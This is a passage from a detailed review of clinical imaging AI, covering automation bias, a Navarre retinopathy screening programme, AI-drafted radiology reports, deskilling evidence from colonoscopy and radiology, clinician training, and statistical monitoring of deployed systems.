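Later studies of other tasks have had mixed results. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that AI helped radiologists detect more brain aneurysms in practice, and in the MASAI trial radiologists with AI detected more breast cancers. Aneurysms and breast cancers may suit AI assistance because the software can point to a specific place for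 the reader to check, but no study has tested this explanation across tasks.

### Family doctors in Navarre

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors in a Spanish screening programme used an AI's advice over several years of routine work. The researchers built the system, NaIA-RD, for the University Hospital of Navarre. Four trained family doctors graded retinal photographs of people with type 2 diabetes and referred suspicious or ungradable cases to an ophthalmologist, who decided whether the patient needed an in-person eye examination.

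From July 2020, the doctors saw whether the AI proposed a referral before they looked at the photographs. The system also highlighted suspected lesions when it proposed a referral for retinopathy. Pinto and colleagues compared 19,828 patients screened before the change with 22,962 screened afterwards.

The doctors had reason to want help. On a sample of 122 past screening decisions, they had detected only 43% of referable cases, compared with 94% for the AI. After the AI's introduction, agreement between the doctors and the AI more than doubled. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it rose from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. But the doctors used the advice very differently:

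| Doctor | Cases read with AI | AI's referral proposals followed | AI's non-referral proposals followed | Cases referred | Cases sent for an eye examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

Doctor 1 almost never referred a patient whom the AI would have cleared, but rejected three-quarters of the AI's referral proposals. Many of these rejections were probably mistakes. An ophthalmologist regraded 328 cases from 2020 and 2021 that the AI had proposed to refer and a family doctor had graded as mild. Without seeing the earlier grades, the ophthalmologist judged 93% of them referable.

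The four doctors read random cases from the same population, so differences between their patients are unlikely to explain the variation in the table. Doctor 3 referred 22.9 percentage points more cases than doctor 1, and 9.5 percentage points more of doctor 3's cases reached an eye examination. About four in ten of the extra referrals therefore led to an examination. At doctor 3's examination rate, about 1,000 more of doctor 1's cases would have had one.

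The doctors rejected some of the AI's proposals for reasons other than distrust. The AI also proposed referring patients with ungradable photographs, whose share rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021. In response, the doctors tried to grade poorer images than before. This kept the ophthalmologists from being overwhelmed, but the doctors may have missed some disease as a result.

Across the programme, the share of patients sent for an eye examination rose from 3.08% in 2018–2019 to 4.65% in 2022–2023, while the referral rate fell by 13.3%. The doctors were therefore choosing patients for referral more accurately. The AI probably contributed, but better photographs may have helped too, since only 7% were ungradable in 2023. One of the four doctors had also left, and the pandemic had disrupted care between the two periods.

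Pinto and colleagues argue that the AI could safely do the first reading alone, because in three and a half years the doctors referred only 180 patients whom it would have cleared, and the ophthalmologists confirmed no sight-threatening retinopathy among them. Two problems weaken this evidence. The doctors saw the AI's proposal first and may have followed it when it wrongly cleared a patient, and no ophthalmologist checked the patients whom both had cleared. Readings from before July 2020, when the doctors did not yet see the AI's answer, would be a fairer test.

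### Ways to keep the clinician's judgement independent

One remedy is to have the clinician read the image before seeing the AI's answer. The strongest evidence comes from the German PRAIM study, in which a safety net warned radiologists only after they had cleared a mammogram that the AI considered suspicious. It caught cancers that an individual reader had missed. This can prevent a miss without influencing the first reading, and it takes little time because most mammograms trigger no warning. It cannot correct a radiologist's false alarms, and radiologists could still become less careful if they rely on the warning.

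Clinicians who read an image before seeing the AI's answer may still defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their rating. Some changed it because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An AI that agrees with a wrong reading could therefore make the clinician more confident in it.

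Agarwal and colleagues also had 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. The study's estimates of how radiologists weigh AI evidence come partly from this group, so reading without the AI first does not seem to correct either error. It does create a record of the unaided reading, which a hospital can compare with the final one to see how often radiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

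Another approach is to show how confident the AI is, so that clinicians know when to rely on it. The radiologists in the American experiment saw the AI's probability for each finding and still did worse when the AI was uncertain. Hiding uncertain predictions might work better, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test this.

Marking the suspicious region gives the reader something to check, but it did not stop inexperienced readers from accepting false aneurysms. In Navarre, doctor 1 did not follow most referral proposals even when lesions were highlighted. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations in general do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

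A more radical solution is to stop combining the two judgements and send each case to either a human or a machine. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this with their experimental data for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. A program used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They valued a radiologist's reading at $10 and counted a false positive as half as bad as a missed finding, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own decisions.

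If a missed finding cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they would do better without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent, but in those cases the AI alone was more accurate than the two together. A radiologist who combined the evidence ideally would work with the AI much more often, so training in how to do this could change the result.

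Nobody in this experiment worked under the divided system. The simulation also covers only one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist who reads an X-ray for lung opacity may notice a broken rib. In the simulation, the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about, so no human would catch an error if that confidence came from a shortcut or a shift in scores at a new hospital.

Dividing the cases could also change how radiologists read the ones they keep. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that if an AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists may read lists with far more cancer than usual and unconsciously change how readily they flag a mammogram as suspicious. Vara's autonomous product divides mammograms in a similar way, so a screening programme that adopts it would need to check for this bias.

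### When the AI drafts the report

Some newer systems draft the whole report for the radiologist to edit. One at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago uses an X-ray, an earlier X-ray for comparison and the reason for the exam to write free text in about three seconds. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) describe a more structured system for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which looks for 63 findings and puts the text into a template.

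The main attraction of AI drafting tools is that they can save time. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford, in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), says that detection and triage tools can slow down radiologists, who have to check every detection. He compares drafting tools to software that writes up a clinic visit, which gives the doctor a draft to work from.

A radiologist can catch an invented finding in an AI draft by checking the place it names, but nothing in the text points to a finding the draft has omitted, so the radiologist still has to search the image as thoroughly as before. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, makes omissions harder to catch, because a fluent description of normal lungs may lead the radiologist to stop searching too soon. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation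 bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

Omissions are also hard to measure. In *RadRef* (2026), two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports, half of them written by AI. The researchers compared the human and AI reports on each image by number of omissions, and the two radiologists' results correlated at only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. A study that relies on one reviewer's count could therefore reach a different conclusion with another reviewer.

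Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested the Northwestern system in live use across 12 hospitals. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from an AI draft with the same number that these radiologists had reported earlier without one. Average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no such change over the period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop. However, radiologists could choose whether to use the draft and may have used it more for easy images.

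Colleagues rated 400 reports that had started from an AI draft and 400 that had not, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in accuracy or omissions. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 reports written with AI and 16 written without it, though these include only the errors that somebody noticed. These results make a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but a small one remains possible. If 5% of ordinary reports contained a serious error, comparing 400 reports of each kind would probably detect a rise to 10% but could easily miss a rise to 7%.

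In the same study, the researchers used the drafts to flag unexpected pneumothorax in 97,651 X-rays, with the system running in silent mode. It found 24 of the 33 cases that met their criteria and had led a radiologist to call the clinical team. In 8 of the 9 it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft said there was no significant pneumothorax. Of the 78 X-rays the system flagged, 22 had no pneumothorax according to the final report. Both kinds of error were rare among so many X-rays, but a radiologist who trusted the drafts would have missed some patients who needed attention.

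AI drafts may help less experienced radiologists more. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray, one from an AI draft and one without, and a senior radiologist reviewed both reports. The average quality score was 4.36 with the draft and 4.12 without it, and reporting time was 18.3% shorter with the draft. At least three of the expert raters preferred the AI-assisted report to the unaided one in 54.3% of cases, but at least three preferred the unedited draft to the unaided report in only 30.4%, so the juniors' editing mattered. The system was weaker at recognising fractures and other subtle findings, which an inexperienced radiologist editing the draft may also miss.

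The time AI saves radiologists may depend on how readily they accept its text. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a 2026 study, three radiologists wrote reports on 50 X-rays with and without an AI that suggested parts of the report. Average writing time fell by 7.8%, a drop that could be due to chance, but it fell by up to 27% for radiologists who accepted many suggestions. Report quality stayed stable, but a department that rewards speed could encourage its radiologists to accept text they have not checked properly.

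A much larger review of finished reports points to better accuracy, not just faster work. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc announced preliminary results for First Read, its investigational drafting system, from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent specialists rated the finished reports without knowing which radiologists had used the system:

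| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewers agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancies | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewers agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancies | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The differences amount to 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-ray reports. They do not contradict the Northwestern result, because a comparison of two sets of 400 reports would usually be too small to detect a change of that size.

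In the announcement, "peer-review study" means that radiologists reviewed other radiologists' reports. Aidoc does not appear to have published a journal paper on the work by early December 2026, and without one, outside researchers cannot check whether the two groups had similar patients and radiologists. The text of a finished report may also anchor reviewers, leading them to overlook the same omission as the radiologist who signed it. A stronger test would be to plant omissions and invented findings in drafts, as the Cologne team did with BI-RADS ratings, and count how many the radiologists correct.

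## Loss of skill and the training of clinicians

Radiologists who work with AI every day may read differently when it is off, or when it misses something. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes this with two terms from Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is the loss of an ability the clinician already had. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to develop an ability because the AI did the work they would have learned it from. A clinician can also keep their skills but stop looking carefully while the AI is on.

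All three lead to missed disease but need different remedies. An experienced radiologist who has stopped searching the image needs to change a habit, while a trainee who never learned to search needs to be taught.

### What kind of study would show each effect

| Effect | Readers | Comparison | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Experienced clinicians | Unaided accuracy before and after months of AI use, alongside colleagues who never used it | The AI users get worse and their colleagues do not |
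| Never-skilling | Trainees assigned at random to learn with or without AI | Unaided accuracy at the end of training | Those who learned with AI do worse |
| Less careful looking | Any clinicians | The same clinicians reading with and without AI, with a camera tracking their eyes | They search less with the AI on and recover once it is off |

The third effect has the most direct evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time. Nothing suggests they had lost the ability to recognise cancer.

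### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the live video. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate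 fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several objections from critics. The patients differed between the two periods, only 19 doctors took part, and nobody recorded how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Two secondary measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the number of advanced adenomas, also showed no significant fall.

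The difference in patients' ages probably explains at most part of the decline in detection. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But the detection rate was 35.6% in patients aged 60 and over and 14.8% in younger patients, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to explain the whole decline, and the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The share of men also rose, which should have increased detection.

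The number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same relative drop as in the detection rate. The drop was not statistically significant because the number varies so much between patients. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, which is more reassuring, though there were only about 90 in total.

The change in workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to treat more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* also mentions the higher workload as a possible explanation. Busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly, but nobody can check this without inspection times. The extra patients may also have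 had fewer adenomas, and the reason for the procedure is unknown for 37% of all patients.

The detection rate for procedures done with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Either the AI made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The rate also fell more among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%). An unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened at the centres that started with the highest rates.

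Other critics accept the result but dispute its meaning. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, argue that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the task, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the ability to spot growths unaided. In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that the damage could be greater for serrated growths, which are harder to see and which the study did not count.

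Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials are now needed. They agreed that serrated growths might show a larger effect. They also suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups could already have been relying on it.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Yuichi Mori also worked on a later, better-designed study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

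| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure was 0.69, so a loss that large is unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors' rate ended higher than it began, but those with the lowest rates did few procedures in the last phase, and there was no significant change after adjusting for which doctor did each procedure. Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss, because these doctors had been practising for well over a year by then. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

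Neither study provides much evidence about radiology or ophthalmology. A colonoscopist steers the camera, and the doctor and software both miss any growth that never comes into view. A radiologist or retinal grader instead receives a finished image and can return to any part of it. But both kinds of work involve searching for small, faint abnormalities, so the Polish result is a reason to look for the same effect in imaging.

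### Direct evidence from radiology and eye care

The only direct evidence on loss of skill in radiology appears to be one study of three radiologists, and there seems to be none in ophthalmology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, searched across medicine and found only the Polish study.

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports on three senior radiologists who had read 980 chest CTs before their hospital had AI. After about 26 months of routine AI use, they stopped using it and read the same scans again unaided, then did so once more after three months without AI. They reported a lung nodule in 37.8% of the scans originally, 26.5% just after they stopped using AI and 43.2% three months later.

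The drop is large, but lasting deskilling is unlikely to explain it because the radiologists recovered. If they had lost the ability to see nodules, they would probably not have regained it and exceeded their old rate within three months. The change came mainly from nodules of 5 mm or less. The radiologists may have got used to letting the AI find these and needed time to start looking for them again.

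There are other explanations. The first readings were real clinical reports, whereas the later ones used the images alone. By the third reading, the radiologists had also seen every scan twice before. There was no reference standard, so some of the extra nodules could be false alarms. A group of radiologists who had never used AI, reading on the same schedule, would have helped separate these possibilities.

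Other studies with relevant titles or data measure something other than loss of skill. In Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), *Upskilling or deskilling?*, eight Italian residents (doctors training as specialists) scored the severity of COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, 50 of them without AI. Their errors fell with AI, and they tended to resist its larger mistakes. The researchers interpret this resistance as resilience to deskilling, but they did not test whether the residents' unaided reading later changed.

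*Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) followed junior radiologists for three years after their Beijing hospital introduced AI. Their rate of missed nodules, judged against senior radiologists' reports, fell from 7.1% in the first year to 4.1% in the third. This is encouraging for radiologists working with AI, but the juniors always had the software available, so the result doesn't show whether their unaided skill improved.

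Deskilling in eye care is a concern but has not yet been measured. In interviews for *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, every interviewee responsible for delivering the technology raised it as a risk. Family doctors in the Navarre screening programme have read retinal photographs with AI since 2020, and the hospital has their earlier unaided decisions. The programme could test for deskilling by having these doctors read new photographs without AI and comparing the results with those earlier decisions.

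### AI as a tutor for trainees

AI can help trainees with the current case, which is easy to confuse with learning. It can also teach them to do better on later cases without AI help.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments. In one, researchers split 12 residents into three groups to learn to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had studied alone scored 38 out of 100 on average, those who had practised with AI scored 52, and those taught by an expert scored 54. The AI group did nearly as well as the expert-taught group, but each group had only about four residents.

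A larger, multicentre randomised trial compared ways of training residents in thyroid nodule ultrasound over 18 months. Residents who trained with AI and those who received extra specialist teaching both became more accurate than those with conventional training.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two experiments in which medical students practised reading X-rays with AI. In one, students who practised on 100 hip X-rays became significantly better at finding fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In the other, students who practised on 15 chest X-rays liked the tool but did no better than a control group. They had far fewer cases and a harder task, since a chest X-ray can show many diseases.

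The same review cites a study in which trainees reached the correct diagnosis on 55% of brain MRI scans with AI and 30% without it. This shows that the AI helped trainees while they were using it, but not that they learned from it. The evidence for RADHawk, a tool that suggests reference material while a trainee writes a report, has the same limitation. Li and colleagues report that it cut reporting time by 162 seconds per case and raised accuracy scores by 14%, but these gains seem to have been measured with the tool in use.

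No imaging trial appears to have tested for never-skilling by randomly assigning trainees to use AI in daily work and later testing them without it. The nearest evidence again comes from colonoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed six doctors into independent work and reported better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. With only six doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily produce that result.

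How AI will affect trainees' skills remains an open question. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and randomly assigned half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. The assistant was meant to help engineers complete the task, whereas the ultrasound tools gave trainees practice cases. Radiology trainees will use AI both to complete tasks and to practise.

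### Training clinicians to handle the AI's errors

Clinicians could also practise on cases where the AI is wrong. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 British mammography readers watched a ten-minute video about the software, then went through 100 cases that showed its decision beside the true diagnosis and the location of any cancer. A hospital could copy this format, but every reader took the training, so the study cannot show whether it improved their decisions.

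The evidence on giving clinicians feedback on their own errors is also indirect. Li and colleagues describe a brain MRI simulator that gave trainees automated feedback. Trainees performed about as well on simulated cases as on real ones, which suggests that the simulator was realistic but does not show that the feedback made them more accurate. Kay Wu's essay *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes using software to search thousands of a trainee's past reports for patterns in their mistakes, but the method is untested.

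A three-day AI programme for radiology residents combined lectures, laboratory sessions and discussions with experts. The residents' confidence in their AI knowledge rose significantly, and 75% said the material applied to their work, but nobody tested whether they read images more accurately. Li and colleagues note that most of the AI curricula they reviewed also report only confidence or satisfaction. More confidence could be harmful if it leads a radiologist to trust a wrong answer from the AI.

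Training is easier to assess for the staff who take retinal photographs, because their aim is a usable image. In the main IDx-DR trial, beginners with four hours of training got a result for nearly all patients. The student at the German diabetes hospital improved within days but did worse after a break of several months. Neither study compared training courses, and one student is a very small sample. Still, the student's decline suggests that operators need a refresher after a long absence.

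### What professional bodies ask clinicians to know

The European Society of Radiology recommends teaching AI throughout a career, from medical school through residency to continuing education, in courses that combine the basics with hands-on use and critical evaluation. According to Li and colleagues, the lists of required skills largely overlap, covering how AI works, where it fails, how data can bias it, how far to rely on it, and how to judge the evidence for a product. Some also include regulation, ethics and legal liability. However, a review of the lists found no consensus across training programmes.

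Practice is far behind these recommendations. Only 10.3% of 136 imaging professionals in an international survey had received formal AI training, and 84.5% of 155 Turkish radiology residents had received none. European law also imposes training duties, which a later section covers.

Most of these requirements concern knowledge. A radiologist could explain automation bias correctly in an exam and still abandon a correct finding because the AI did not mark it. Training therefore also needs to include scored practice in reading images.

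### A syllabus for clinicians who use imaging AI

| Item | What staff do | Resting on evidence | Resting on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local error rates | Learn how often the software is wrong at their own hospital | Error rates differ between hospitals | Knowing them improves decisions |
| Known blind spots | Study local examples of disease the software missed | Products miss some types of disease more often | Studying examples helps readers catch them |
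| When to overrule | Practise on a mix of right and wrong AI answers | Readers follow wrong answers | Practice reduces this |
| Reporting a failure | Submit a trial report | None | All of it |
| Unassisted reading | Read some cases without AI and take a regular test | Weak signs of a decline after AI use | How much reading is enough |
| Retinal photography | Practise under supervision, with a refresher after a break | Small studies of beginners | The length and timing of courses |

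Hospitals should give staff local error rates as counts. At the Danish hospital with the older bleed detector, staff could have learned that about 21 of every 100 flags were correct and that the software missed 8 of 63 bleeds. Readers also need to avoid the mistake radiologists made in the American chest X-ray experiment, where they treated the AI's answer as independent evidence.

What the software misses depends on the product. A training session for a bleed detector might use small bleeds and old bleeds. A session for a retinal system might use maculopathy with otherwise mild disease, or signs of glaucoma that the software was not built to detect.

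The rules for overruling the AI can be short:

- Record your own reading before looking at the AI's answer.
- Never drop a finding just because the AI did not mark it.
- Dismiss a mark only after examining the place and deciding what harmless thing it shows.
- If you still disagree with the AI on something that would change treatment, ask a colleague.

The practice cases should contain a realistic share of AI errors, because readers who see the AI fail in half of them may learn to ignore it. The test should count how often readers abandon their own correct findings and how often they reject correct AI flags, because a course could reduce one error by increasing the other.

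*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection on CT, found that looking at the AI's marks after an initial reading added about 78 seconds per case, while showing them from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Wu recommends reading the scan before seeing the AI's marks, particularly for trainees, who do not yet have the experience to recognise when the AI is wrong.

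A failure report should include the image, the AI's output, the software version, the eventual diagnosis and any effect on the patient's care. Staff need to know who receives it. They should also report errors that a colleague caught before they harmed a patient, since these reveal the same weakness.

Regular unassisted reading gives clinicians practice, but it is a poor way to measure one person's skill because each reader sees too few cancers. The British mammography readers averaged about 6,000 examinations a year, which would include 36 cancers at a rate of 6 per 1,000 women. Reliably detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes about 200 cancers before the change and 200 after it, and one reader would need more than five years to see each 200. A hospital can instead test its readers on stored cases with known diagnoses, or pool the results of many readers.

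Using stored cases also avoids depriving patients of AI that might have helped them. No study has established how many cases a radiologist needs to read unaided, or how often, to keep the skill. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

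## Monitoring a system after it is switched on

Imaging software needs regular testing because a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a software update can lower its accuracy. Some vendors do not monitor their products' accuracy at individual hospitals, and others monitor it incompletely, according to Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*.

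### From past scans to routine use

A cautious hospital introduces software in stages. It first tests the software on its own past scans with known diagnoses, then runs it on live scans in silent mode. Next, it releases the software to a few clinicians. If that goes well, it gives everyone access but keeps checking the results, and switches the software off if they cross a set limit.

In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that is built around these stages and that they have installed at six Canadian centres. PACS-AI copies scans from the hospital's archive, runs AI models on the hospital's own computers and shows the results in an image viewer. The heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use it on current patients, while the other four centres mainly analyse past scans. One of its most advanced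 models, CathEF, uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat.

A model must have a label before clinicians can see its results, listing its intended patients, its accuracy in different groups and its known failures. When one team audited all its models, it found missing files and a label that named the wrong type of image. It also found that the same model could give different results with different versions of a common software library. The team now ships each model with ten test examinations so that a hospital can confirm that its installation reproduces the expected output, although ten are far too few to measure accuracy.

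*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of Google's mammography AI in 2023 at 12 sites belonging to two London screening services. The researchers had set the AI's threshold using mammograms from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was recommending recall for far more women than the first human reader was, a problem that past scans had not revealed. They therefore raised the threshold.

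| Share of women recalled | AI, first threshold | Human, same period | AI, second threshold | Human, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI still ranked the mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, so the problem was the threshold. Newer equipment may have contributed. In the team's tests on older mammograms, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one. A single correction was not enough, because even with the second threshold, the AI recalled twice as many women as the human reader at one service.

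A limited release shows how clinicians respond to the results. The Montreal installation has 25 users, and over six months the number of procedures in which they consulted a result rose from about 50 to about 110 a month.

Hospitals also need to count the scans for which the software gives no result. Between June and July 2026, the three heart models in Montreal completed 515 of 607 jobs. The other 92 failed because the examination contained no suitable images. Flanders and colleagues studied a bleed detector at 14 American hospitals but had no count of failed scans, so they could not tell how many patients the software had left out.

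PACS-AI also collects clinicians' ratings of the results. Over 13 weeks in Montreal, clinicians rated 638 reports, or 14.9% of the total, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. In 41 of the 140 negative ratings, clinicians reported that the AI had missed a relevant finding. The overall share of poor reports could be anywhere from about 3%, if all the unrated reports were satisfactory, to 22%, if they resembled the rated ones. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged cases and at cases where they disagree with the AI, so the ratings are a biased measure of accuracy.

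### Waiting for the true diagnosis

Measuring accuracy requires the true diagnosis, which doctors often learn late or never. If the software and the radiologist both miss a small brain bleed and it heals, nobody will record the error. In breast screening, the wait can last years. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months after a mammogram and counted 2,001 cancers. The first screening had detected 876, another 336 appeared before the next screening, and the next screening found the other 789.

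The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% for the cancers that the original screening had detected, but 54.1% for all 2,001 cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The 54.1% figure probably includes cancers that were invisible on the first mammogram, but a service that checks its software against this year's diagnoses can only calculate sensitivity for the cancers that screening detected.

Even when diagnoses arrive quickly, a hospital needs enough of them to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Suppose sensitivity used to be p₀ and the hospital wants to detect a fall to p₁. The number of confirmed positive cases it needs is approximately:

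n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (a one-sided test). Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 95% to 85%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 43.4, which rounds up to 44

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 10 bleeds a week | Mammograms at 6 cancers per 1,000 |
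|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 75% | 14 | 1–2 weeks | 2,300 |
| 95% to 85% | 44 | 4–5 weeks | 7,300 |
| 95% to 90% | 150 | 15 weeks | 25,000 |

The hospital could raise an alarm if the software missed five or more of 44 bleeds. The chance of an alarm, calculated exactly, would be 81% if sensitivity had fallen to 85% and 7% if it were still 95%.

Many hospitals see fewer than ten bleeds a week. In the 14 hospitals that Flanders and colleagues studied, the software flagged 1,469 of 29,766 head CTs over ten months, or about 2.4 per hospital per week. If the number of bleeds was similar to the number of flagged scans, an average hospital would need about 18 weeks to collect 44 bleeds. The wait for mammograms is longer than the table suggests, because some of the cancers in those 7,300 examinations, including the ones that everybody missed, will surface only years later.

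Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate 12 times a year, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the software's performance never changes. A stricter limit would reduce false alarms, but the hospital would then need more cases to detect a real fall in performance.

### Watching the images and the flag rate

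Because confirmed diagnoses are scarce and slow to arrive, hospitals also monitor signals that are available immediately, such as the images themselves. A program can compare this week's scans with earlier ones, for instance by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the images have changed in some way.

However, the change may be harmless. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that looks for tumours in microscope images of tissue. Their baseline images came from three hospitals with the same scanner, and their new images came from two hospitals with different scanners. All four of their measures showed a large shift at both new hospitals. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one, which would make it useless for most purposes, but rose slightly at the other.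 By one measure, the shift was about twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose.

Guan and Zhou found that the model's confidence was a better guide. They took the average distance of its tumour probabilities from 0.5 and doubled it, giving an index from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (complete confidence). The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where accuracy dropped sharply, and rose by about 0.1 at the other hospital.

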